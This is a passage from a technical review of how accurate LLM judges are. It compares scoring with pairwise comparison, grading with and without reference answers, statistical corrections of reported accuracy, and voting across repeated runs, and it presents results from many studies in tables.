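| GPT-5, best of four, all six pairs | 40 questions | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the test on pairs, GPT-5's scores tied 60% of the time and its comparisons 4%. Where there was no tie, the scores agreed with the labels 75% of the time and the comparisons 81%, so most of the comparisons' advantage came from breaking ties. The scoring prompt asked for a single number with no explanation, and the comparison prompt told the judge to avoid ties. Accuracy was one of the scoring prompt's four criteria but not one of the comparison prompt's, which were relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness.

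Scoring did better than comparison in both tests where the judge compared all six pairs, and it used less than half as many tokens. But the tests were small, and recovery was higher with only four of the six comparisons (14.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2% for GPT-5) than with all six. Extra comparisons from the same judge shouldn't normally lower recovery, so the differences may be partly noise.

GPT-5's scores recovered 21% of the possible gain in the main test and 80% on the 40 questions, so the two sets of questions must differ in some important way, perhaps in how similar the candidate answers were. A judge can't recover 80% if it often ties the best answer with much worse ones, so comparisons had few harmful ties to break on those 40 questions.

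The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the format. On 500 of the Chatbot Arena questions, recovery from single scores ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2.

One part of the study does use correctness. It covers 512 maths problems with 32 attempts each, all labelled right or wrong. For such labels, the variation splits according to the share p of attempts that are right on each problem:

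total variance = variance of p across problems + average of p(1 − p).

If a model always solves half the problems and always fails the rest, all the variation in correctness is between problems, and no judge can improve on a random pick. If it solves every problem half the time, all the variation is within problems, and a good judge helps a lot. On the maths set, 70% of the variation was within problems, compared with 19% in the main dataset.

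Even so, scores recovered only about 30% of the possible gain on the maths problems. Landesberg didn't run comparisons on those problems, so the study doesn't show whether scoring or comparing is better at finding a correct answer.

### Averaging yes/no verdicts before comparing

Zhao and colleagues come closer to answering that, because they measured what comparisons added to averaged yes/no verdicts. Their system uses comparisons only to break near-ties. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, wrote and judged 200 solutions to each problem. The table shows how many problems each method got right in a single run. The simplest method uses no judge and takes the most common final answer.

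| Benchmark | Problems | Most common answer | Averaged verdicts | Averaged verdicts, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (one exam) | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On the reasoning and AIME problems, averaging verdicts produced most of the improvement over choosing the most common answer. On MATH, averaging did slightly worse than choosing the most common answer, and the system did better only with the comparisons. The top three solutions to a MATH problem had an average approval of nearly 90%, which left little room to separate them.

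On one AIME problem, averaging repeated yes/no verdicts on each solution was enough to identify the only correct one among 200, without comparing solutions. The correct solution, which gave the answer 601, got a yes in 98% of its verdicts, while the highest share for any wrong solution was 76%. Of the wrong solutions, 124 gave the same answer, 1, and none of those got a yes in more than 36% of verdicts. With only one verdict per solution, dozens of wrong solutions would almost certainly have passed along with the correct one.

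Comparing solutions only at the end kept the number of comparison calls low. Each pair took 100 calls, so comparing three finalists took 300. Fifty verdicts on each of 200 solutions take 10,000 calls. Comparing all 19,900 pairs of solutions 100 times each would have taken nearly two million.

The same paper tested both formats on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, taken from problems left over from these experiments. In the scoring task, the judge saw one answer and labeled it correct or incorrect. In the comparison task, it saw both answers, was told that at least one was right, and was advised to look for disagreements between them.

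The results for yes/no verdicts can be converted into a choice between the two answers. If the judge passes one answer and fails the other, the answer that passes wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides. The chance of picking the right answer is then

½ + ½ × (share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed).

This equals the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, even if the judge's errors on the two answers are correlated. The fourth column below shows this value, calculated from the paper's figures.

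| Judge | Right answers passed | Wrong answers failed | Choice from yes/no verdicts | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

Only one of the five judges was clearly better at comparing. Three did about equally well either way, and GPT-4o did worse than chance when comparing. These are old models and unusually hard pairs, but the result still weighs against the view that comparing is easier in general, because most of the judges did no better at it despite its advantages, including the guarantee.

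### The same criteria in both formats

More recently, Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, compared two judging formats using the same candidates, judge and criteria. The judge assessed eight answers to each problem on five separate criteria, such as logical soundness. In one format, it gave each answer a yes or no on each criterion, and the answer with the most yeses won, with ties broken at random. In the other, the answers competed in a knockout tournament, and the answer that won on more criteria won each match.

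They also ran a knockout with five general comparisons per match, asking the judge only which solution was better. GPT-5-mini judged the answers from GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct on two maths contests, the multiple-choice part of a very hard general exam, and a task that requires a legal chess move.

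| Answers from | Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes/no on five criteria | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Five general comparisons | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Comparisons on five criteria | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most common answer | 96.7 | 50.5 | 48.0 | 99.0 |
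| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes/no on five criteria | 96.7 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Five general comparisons | 95.3 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Comparisons on five criteria | 98.0 | 54.8 | 49.7 | 98.7 |

With the same criteria, comparisons did better than yes/no verdicts in every column. They also did better with answers from the much weaker Qwen3-8B, and on a fifth task, choosing strong chess moves, which has no single right answer. Comparisons came out ahead in all 15 cases. Guan and Du tested ten of the differences for statistical significance, and seven were significant. On the tasks with a single right answer, the gains ranged from 1.3 to 8 points.

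But yes/no verdicts on five criteria beat five general comparisons in all eight columns of results above. For GPT-5.2 on AIME, using separate criteria helped more than showing the judge two answers instead of one. Switching from general comparisons to comparisons on separate criteria added 13 points, while switching from yes/no verdicts to comparisons on the same criteria added 5.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither its yes/no verdicts nor its general comparisons beat taking the most common answer, which needs no judge. This may be because Gemini 2.5 Flash is the weaker model. Programs and proofs don't usually have a most common answer, because two correct ones seldom match word for word.

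The comparisons also used more computation. Scoring eight answers on five criteria takes 40 yes/no verdicts. The knockout has seven matches, each judged on five criteria in both orders, which takes 70 calls. Each call contains two answers, so the judge reads 140 answers instead of 40.

### Why comparisons usually win these tests

This is partly because single scores tie too often, which has more to do with the scale than with judging answers separately. Even when Kwok and colleagues had a judge score both attempts together, coarse scores tied in 27% of pairs on Terminal-Bench. Using the judge's probabilities for up to 20 grades, instead of only its most likely grade, raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. Landesberg found that averaging five scores per answer also helped, cutting ties for first place from 99% of questions to 29%.

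None of the experiments in which comparisons won on correctness used this kind of finer score as the pointwise baseline. Most also had the judge read each answer more often when comparing:

| Experiment | Candidates | Readings of each answer, scoring | Readings of each answer, comparing | Better format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 in each order | comparing |
| Singh and colleagues | 16 | 1 | 2 to 6 on average | comparing |
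| Guan and Du | 8 | 5 | 17.5 on average | comparing |
| Landesberg, pairs | 2 | 1 | 1 | comparing |
| Landesberg, all six pairs | 4 | 1 | 3 | scoring |

Extra readings can't fully explain why comparisons did better. In the experiments on single pairs, the judge read each answer once per verdict in both formats, and comparisons were still more accurate. Jiang and colleagues tested both orders, but they averaged the accuracy and didn't combine the verdicts. Scores tied about half the time or more in those tests, so coarse scores are the more likely cause. In the tournaments, extra readings, finer results and seeing a second answer could each have contributed, but the experiments don't show how much.

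A fairer test would give both formats the same number of tokens, and the pointwise format would use its tokens to score each answer several times and average the scores. The work of Zhao and colleagues suggests that adding comparisons to these averages would still help when the top answers are nearly tied, but much less than adding them to single scores does.

The pairs in *CodeJudgeBench* also favour comparison, because each is certain to contain a correct program. Comparisons still won in the tournaments, which had no such guarantee, so they don't depend on this advantage. Without the guarantee, though, the winning answer can be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best method was comparison on five criteria, which chose a correct answer from GPT-5.2 15.0% of the time, so 85% of the answers that won the tournament were wrong. Yes/no verdicts chose a correct answer 12.7% of the time.

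## Single-answer grades checked against known labels

A judge can pick the best of several answers without determining whether any of them is correct. Researchers measure how often its pass and fail grades are right by comparing each grade with an expert's verdict or a known correct answer.

### Short answers with a reference

For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions about fire-safety rules that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official replies. One person asked whether a sports facility's corridors, toilets and stairs count as floor area when calculating how many people it may hold. GPT-4o answered such questions and then graded its own answers against the official replies. It returned 1 if an answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers also graded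 the answers, using the official replies and the relevant laws. The table shows the results as shares of all graded answers.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, and nearly all its errors were false rejections. It failed 15% of the right answers (10.8/72.0) and passed 3% of the wrong ones (0.9/28.0). Almost 99% of the answers it passed were right, but more than a quarter of the answers it failed were also right. As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy was 62% by the judge's grades and 72% by human grades.

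According to Chae and colleagues, most false rejections happened when the official reply was short and the answer gave more detail. They also mention the opposite case, where the judge rejected a correct answer for not being specific enough. The prompt may have caused some of those rejections, because it required answers to be comprehensive as well as correct.

A reference can also leave out valid answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied trivia and general-knowledge questions from EVOUNA, a dataset that lists accepted answers for each question. Their annotators saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. By their estimate, about 30% of the answers the dataset marks incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct were wrong.

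A judge that sees only the list tends to fail correct answers that the list omits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, giving yes/no verdicts with the list in its prompt, failed 19.8% of the correct answers and passed 2.7% of the wrong ones. These rates are close to those in the fire-safety study. The judge was still a large improvement over a program that required an exact match with the list, which failed 82% of the correct answers.

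Feng and colleagues' remedy, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the list, unless it also contains a serious factual error. If there is no match, the judge consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia. The search for this note uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias it towards supporting evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, FactForm gave correct answers an average score of 0.918, compared with 0.802 from the yes/no judge, but the average for wrong answers also rose, from 0.027 to 0.073. FactForm also cost about four times as much and was less accurate than the yes/no judge on the answers that the dataset marks correct. It is therefore most useful where the list is incomplete or out of date.

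Grading against a good reference doesn't require an especially strong model. In *Judge's Verdict*, 54 models and three people per answer graded 1,994 answers against references, giving no, half or full credit. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The human graders had an average kappa of 0.80 with each other. The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from 2024, reached 0.81.

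### Without a reference

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much accuracy judges lose when they aren't given the correct answer. The 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells, and a program computes the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Some questions ask for a single figure from one paper, and others for a median or the number of papers that meet a condition. Six question-answering systems, all using Qwen3-14B, wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

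Three judges gave each answer a yes/no verdict under three conditions: with the computed answer and a rule for how close to it an answer had to be, with the material the system had retrieved, and with only the question and the answer. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other columns and the true share of correct answers.

| Judge | What it saw besides the question and answer | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Reported accuracy (true: 20.4%) | Share of passes that were wrong |
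|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | computed answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | computed answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% | 75% |
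| Qwen3-8B | computed answer | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | nothing | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% | 74% |

When given the computed answer, Claude Opus 5.5 made almost no mistakes. Without it, Claude's verdicts were right 84.9% of the time, only modestly better than the 79.6% it would have scored by failing every answer. The two Qwen models did much worse, at 55% and 49%.

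The retrieved material barely helped Claude. It was usually up to eight passages from papers, which can't confirm a median over hundreds of devices. With this material, Claude reported an accuracy of 20.8%, which was almost exactly right, but only because it failed a third of the correct answers and passed about the same number of wrong ones.

Without the computed answer, the Qwen judges also ranked the worst system first. This system answered from memory, and only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-14B passed 68% of the system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B passed 91%.

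These questions are an extreme case, since no judge could work out such a median from the question alone, whereas a judge can solve the bookshop sum. *No Free Labels* found that judges without a reference matched experts well only on questions the judges could answer themselves. A reference should therefore help most when the question is too hard for the judge.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that extra information made a judge much more accurate on questions with a single right answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, was 64.5% without help, 85.2% with the relevant background knowledge, and 91.9% with the reference answer instead. Part of the gain from the reference answer is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats it.

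When judges lack a reference, they often grade too generously. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that their judges gave wrong answers too much credit in three languages. In some settings, adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts, and human annotations generally supported the changes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* attributes high scores to most answers looking good when there is nothing to compare them with. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception in the solar-cell study, where it was more likely to fail a right answer than to pass a wrong one.

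References also help with open-ended tasks, where there is no single right answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had judges score answers one at a time from 1 to 5, then checked whether the answer that people preferred got the higher score. For 11 open-weight models, a reference raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, accuracy rose only from 80.0% to 81.7%.

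The labels in that study are preferences about chat answers, summaries and instruction-following, so the gains may not carry over to correctness. The two prompts also differed in more than the reference. When the same researchers had the 11 models compare pairs, their method gained 6.8 points over the basic prompt, and 1.4 of those points came from rewording the prompt without adding a reference.

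### When the reference is wrong

A judge that relies on a reference answer will also copy that answer's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had models mark physics exam answers when given no solution, a correct solution, or a deliberately false one. On structured questions, the models' marks differed from the human marks by an average of 4% to 12% of the available marks with no solution or a correct one, and by 29% to 60% with the false one. Some correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from the false solution.

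The models still ranked the answers in roughly the right order. The rank correlation between Gemini's marks and the human marks was 0.85 when Gemini was given no solution and 0.74 when it was given the false one. Checking only the ranking would have missed most of the damage.

But judges don't always grade by the reference. Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with incorrect ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. The same conflict could arise with a correct reference if the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example because a law has changed.

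A correct reference can mislead a judge when it is only one of many acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested judges on 310 summaries and found that giving them a reference led them to mark more correct sentences as wrong. The increase was statistically significant under one scoring method but not under another, so the evidence for this harm is much weaker than the evidence that references help on questions with one answer.

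### Long solutions and partial credit

Knowing the final answer is enough to decide only part of a long solution's grade. *RealMath-Eval* contains 224 solutions by high-school students to 14 exam problems on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. Experts marked each solution step by step. Four judges then marked the same solutions, reasoning through the steps before giving a mark. Each judge had a reference solution and a marking scheme with the points for each step.

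The researchers also had language models write 224 student-style solutions to the same problems, and experts marked these the same way.

| Judge | Exact mark, students' solutions | Exact mark, models' solutions | Off by 2 or more points, students | Off by 2 or more points, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 58% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 68% | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 52% | 41% | 27% |
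| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 37% | 49% | 43% |

A second person re-marked 50 of the students' solutions, giving the same mark as the first expert 82% of the time and never differing by two points or more. The marking scheme was therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently, so ambiguity in the scheme can't explain most of the judges' errors.

The researchers looked at 64 students' solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's grade was off by at least two points. In 26, the main problem was how severely to penalize an error. Gemini often gave partial credit for steps that followed from a miscalculation, where the marking scheme gave none. In 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The other 18 involved skipped steps or an unusual layout.

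All four judges did better on the models' solutions than on the students'. The researchers found that the models' mistakes were more alike and easier for a language model to predict than the students'. Rewriting solutions to change their surface style didn't close the gap. A different mix of marks could still explain part of the gap, since a flawless solution is easier to mark exactly than a half-right one.

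*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern with legal answers. The tasks are German exam cases, in which a student must name the governing rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and reach a conclusion. The researchers selected 45 solutions, 15 written by people unaided, 15 by people working with AI, and 15 by models. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing who wrote it. GPT-5.4-mini also marked them from 0 to 100, using a reference solution and the same ten criteria.

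The judge's marks correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76 and differed from it by 10.8 points on average. The judge and the reviewers agreed on whether a solution passed with a kappa of 0.60. Overall, the judge was as strict as the reviewers.

Legal marking is noisy even among experts. The highest and lowest of the three marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. If reviewers' marks are roughly normally distributed, this spread means that one reviewer would typically differ from the average of the other two by about 14 points. The 10.8-point gap between the judge and the average of three reviewers therefore doesn't show that the judge is worse than a reviewer.

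Agreement was lower for model-written solutions (a correlation of 0.64) than for human-written ones (0.76). On whether a solution reached the right result, the correlation was 0.62 for model-written solutions and 0.76 for human-written ones. When Nagl and colleagues instead used the marks of the person who had set each task as the standard, the judge did at least as well as three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but worse than all five on model-written ones.

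I don't put much weight on the drop in correlation alone, because with 15 solutions, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. Correlation also falls when the solutions are closer in quality, even if the judge's errors are no larger. The replacement test is more worrying, because the drop appeared with all six judges the researchers tried. Fluent writing can hide a missing step in a legal answer, and models write fluently. But two studies with different subjects and measures can't show whether judges are generally better at grading people or models.

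### Yes or no, or a finer scale

Few experiments change only the grading scale while keeping the judge and the answers fixed, but Feng and colleagues came close. They had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade the same answers, using the same reference lists, with a yes/no verdict, a five-point scale, and a score between 0 and 1. They then converted all the grades to a 0-to-1 range and averaged two runs.

| Format | Average score of wrong answers | Average shortfall of right answers | Average of the two errors | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one |
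|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 89.4% |
| Five points | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 93.0% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 92.1% |

The last column counts a tie as half. The three formats had almost the same average error, but the yes/no judge was stricter, and the finer scales ordered the answers better.

Much of the difference in ordering comes from ties between yes/no verdicts. A single run would have given about 88.8% in the last column, and averaging two runs raised it only to 89.4%.

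The table counts a score of 0.25 for a wrong answer as a quarter of a mistake. It doesn't show how accurate the finer scales would be if a cut-off turned their scores into pass or fail, so it gives no reason to prefer them over a yes/no verdict for that purpose.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scoring scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. People and models used each scale to score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. They could give fractional scores on all three, so the shorter scales weren't necessarily coarser. People and models agreed best on the scale from 0 to 5. This result is about agreement more than accuracy, because the criteria included qualities such as helpfulness and the human scores could change with the scale.

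### From reported accuracy to true accuracy

Even a fairly good judge can produce a misleading accuracy estimate when most answers are wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It then passes 27 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, so the estimated accuracy is 41% instead of 30%, and about a third of the answers it passes are wrong.

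The same judge gives very different results when the share of correct answers changes:

| Truly correct | Judge reports | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 67% |
| 30% | 41% | 34% |
| 50% | 55% | 18% |
| 80% | 76% | 5% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 1% |

This judge overstates the accuracy of systems that are less than 67% accurate and understates the accuracy of those above 67%. If one system is 10 points more accurate than another, the judge reports a difference of only 7 points.

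If the two pass rates are known, one can work backwards to the true share. The reported share is

reported = true × (pass rate for right answers) + (1 − true) × (pass rate for wrong answers),

and solving for the true share gives

true = (reported − pass rate for wrong answers) / (pass rate for right answers − pass rate for wrong answers).

In the example, this is (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which 14 of the 41 passing answers are wrong.

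Estimating the two pass rates requires labelling a sample of answers. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognized 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly judged 3 of the other 94 to be similar. The paper then used these rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

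Correcting the judge's pass rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. Suppose someone labels 200 randomly drawn answers in the worked example, and the judge grades an unlimited number of others. The share of the 200 that are correct estimates the true 30% to within about 6 points at 95% confidence. The formula, using pass rates estimated from the same 200 answers, is accurate only to within about 7 points.

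A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes, combines the two kinds of evidence:

estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − its pass rate on the labelled sample).

If the judge passes a larger share of answers in the full set than in the sample, the sample probably has a smaller share of correct answers than the full set, so the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the labels. With the best weight, about 0.6 here, the estimate is accurate to within about 5 points.

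The same pass rates could be used in the Rogan-Gladen formula for many systems without new labels, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. In Han and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 without a reference passed 69.3% of right answers and 11.1% of wrong ones across all six systems. For one system, which wrote and ran database queries, Claude passed 46.6% of the wrong answers and put the system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. Correcting 66.4% with the overall rates gives (0.664 − 0.111) / (0.693 − 0.111), or 95%, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

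The formula is also unstable when a judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Without a reference, Qwen3-14B passed 58.9% of the right answers about solar cells and 45.7% of the wrong ones, a difference of 13.2 points. The formula divides by this difference, so a 1-point error in the reported accuracy becomes an error of about 7.6 points in the corrected accuracy.

If the judge finds no defects, no correction can recover the true rate, because the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever that rate is. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, while people confirmed 23.

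### Why a reliability coefficient doesn't measure accuracy

KR-20 is a statistic that can be computed without labels, which are expensive. Designers of written tests use it for items marked right or wrong. It is high when people who do well on one item tend to do well on the others. For a judge that marks answers against a checklist, the answers take the place of the people and the points on the checklist take the place of the items.

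For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist. Zhu chose which points to include in each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers, and 180 of its replies were usable. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so using it to measure the judge's quality would give a perfect judge almost the same score as Claude.

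The reason is visible in a simplified version of the formula:

KR-20 ≈ K × c / (1 + (K − 1) × c),

where K is the number of points on the checklist and c is the average correlation between them. With K = 10 and Zhu's c of 0.098, this gives 0.52. The true verdicts don't appear anywhere in the formula.

KR-20 depends heavily on which answers the judge marks. If all the answers cover about the same number of points, an answer that includes one point is no more likely to include another, and KR-20 is near zero even for a perfect judge. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with Claude's error rate, 4.72% of points, got a KR-20 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in coverage. Errors can even raise KR-20, as when a judge is too generous to some answers on every point, which makes the points more strongly correlated.

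Repeating the same grading doesn't measure accuracy. When Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 300 answers again without a reference, 97.3% of its verdicts stayed the same, even though it marked 31% of the correct answers in the full set as wrong.

Correlation with human scores uses labels, but it can miss a constant bias. *Judge's Verdict* gives the example of a judge that marks every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. This judge could have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45.

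Zhu recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections against known labels, overall and for each point on the checklist. Claude credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and overlooked 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, which suggests rewriting those five first.

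## Experiments in asking the same judge several times

Experiments that ask the same judge several times have to measure both how many runs it takes to find the judge's usual verdict and whether that verdict is right more often than the verdict from a single run.

### How many votes until the verdict settles

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. A single comparison matched the majority verdict of the 50 in 86.6% of cases. On average, it took three comparisons to reach 90% agreement with that verdict and 11 to reach 95%.

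Few pairs were close to these averages. On 14 pairs, the judges gave almost the same verdict every time, so one comparison was enough for 90% and three for 95%. On the other 15 pairs, reaching 90% took 15 comparisons, and 50 were too few for 95%.

The number of votes rises steeply as a judge gets closer to an even split. For a verdict with two possible values, the binomial formula gives these figures:

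| How often the judge gives its usual verdict | Votes for the majority to match it 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | about 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

These results measure how much the judge agrees with itself. The study had no labels for which answer was better, so the "incorrect" outcomes it reports, about 14 per 100 single comparisons, are those that differ from the judge's own majority verdict. Collecting 270 votes on a pair the judge splits 55/45 would show only that the judge slightly prefers one answer.

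Some of the flips may also come from the order of the answers, which the study shuffled between runs. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely token, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with its majority verdict in 2.8% of runs, down from 13.3%. GPT-4.1-mini still did so in 7.9%, down from 13.9%, and on one pair its verdicts split evenly. The study attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in OpenAI's systems. But a judge that always picked the first answer would also split evenly if the order was random, and repeating the comparison in one fixed order would have hidden that bias.

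Scores for single answers were noisy too, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points out of 10 across repeated scores for the same answer. A single score therefore usually falls within about 1.2 points of the judge's average for that answer. GPT-4.1-mini's average scores for the two answers in a pair typically differed by 0.36 points, and distinguishing averages that close would take about 22 scores for each answer.

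### Whether the majority is more accurate

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested three open-weight models on labelled summaries of news articles. Each model judged every summary three times, giving a yes/no verdict on whether it was consistent with its article. One summary, for example, wrongly said that somebody had captured a white whale off the Western Isles, while the article was about the whale swimming up the coast of Australia. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy.

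| Judge | Single run, on average | Majority of three | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into a Qwen model) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority vote scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than the average single run for all three judges. If the errors had been independent and equally common on both kinds of summary, three votes would have raised Qwen3-32B to about 89%. The actual gain was about an eighth of what independence would give for Qwen3-32B, about 30% for DeepSeek-R1, and about half for Llama.

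The judges' consistency explains this order. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Llama scored 0.33, DeepSeek-R1 0.63 and Qwen3-32B 0.79. A more consistent judge repeats more of its mistakes, so voting corrects fewer of them.

Switching off sampling makes a judge's verdicts repeatable, but it doesn't provide the benefit of a vote over several sampled verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it also hurts accuracy. Their evidence for this is weak, because accuracy dropped by 0.2 to 0.7 points and single runs varied by about as much or more.

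When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, choosing the most likely token at every step can do worse than taking the majority verdict of random runs. Choosing this way produces a single chain of reasoning, which can end in a verdict that most other chains don't reach. If the judge gives its verdict immediately, then given enough runs the two methods should agree, because the most likely verdict is also the one that most runs produce.

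### The mean or the likeliest score

If a judge scores an answer without reasoning first, a single call can replace repeated calls, because the probabilities of the possible scores show how repeated runs would split. The probability-weighted mean is the value that the average of repeated runs would approach, and the most probable score (the mode) is the one they would give most often.

Wang and colleagues compared the two when the judge scored answers separately, scored two answers in one prompt, or named the better of two. The judge either wrote a brief explanation first or answered directly. The table shows how often two of their judges preferred the right answer in RewardBench's pairs, with half credit for ties.

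| Judge and format | Explanation first: mode | Explanation first: mean | No explanation: mode | No explanation: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, two scores in one prompt | 86.7% | 87.1% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o, naming the better answer | 88.4% | 88.6% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, separate scores | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
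| Llama 3.1 8B, two scores in one prompt | 71.7% | 72.1% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, naming the better answer | 68.9% | 74.2% | 58.9% | 68.6% |

The mean score did better than the likeliest score in all 12 comparisons. For GPT-4o, the gain was meaningful only when the judge scored answers separately, and almost all of it came from ties. When GPT-4o gave no explanation, its likeliest scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those. A tie earns half credit, so the mean gained 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, from these pairs, out of a total gain of 4 points.

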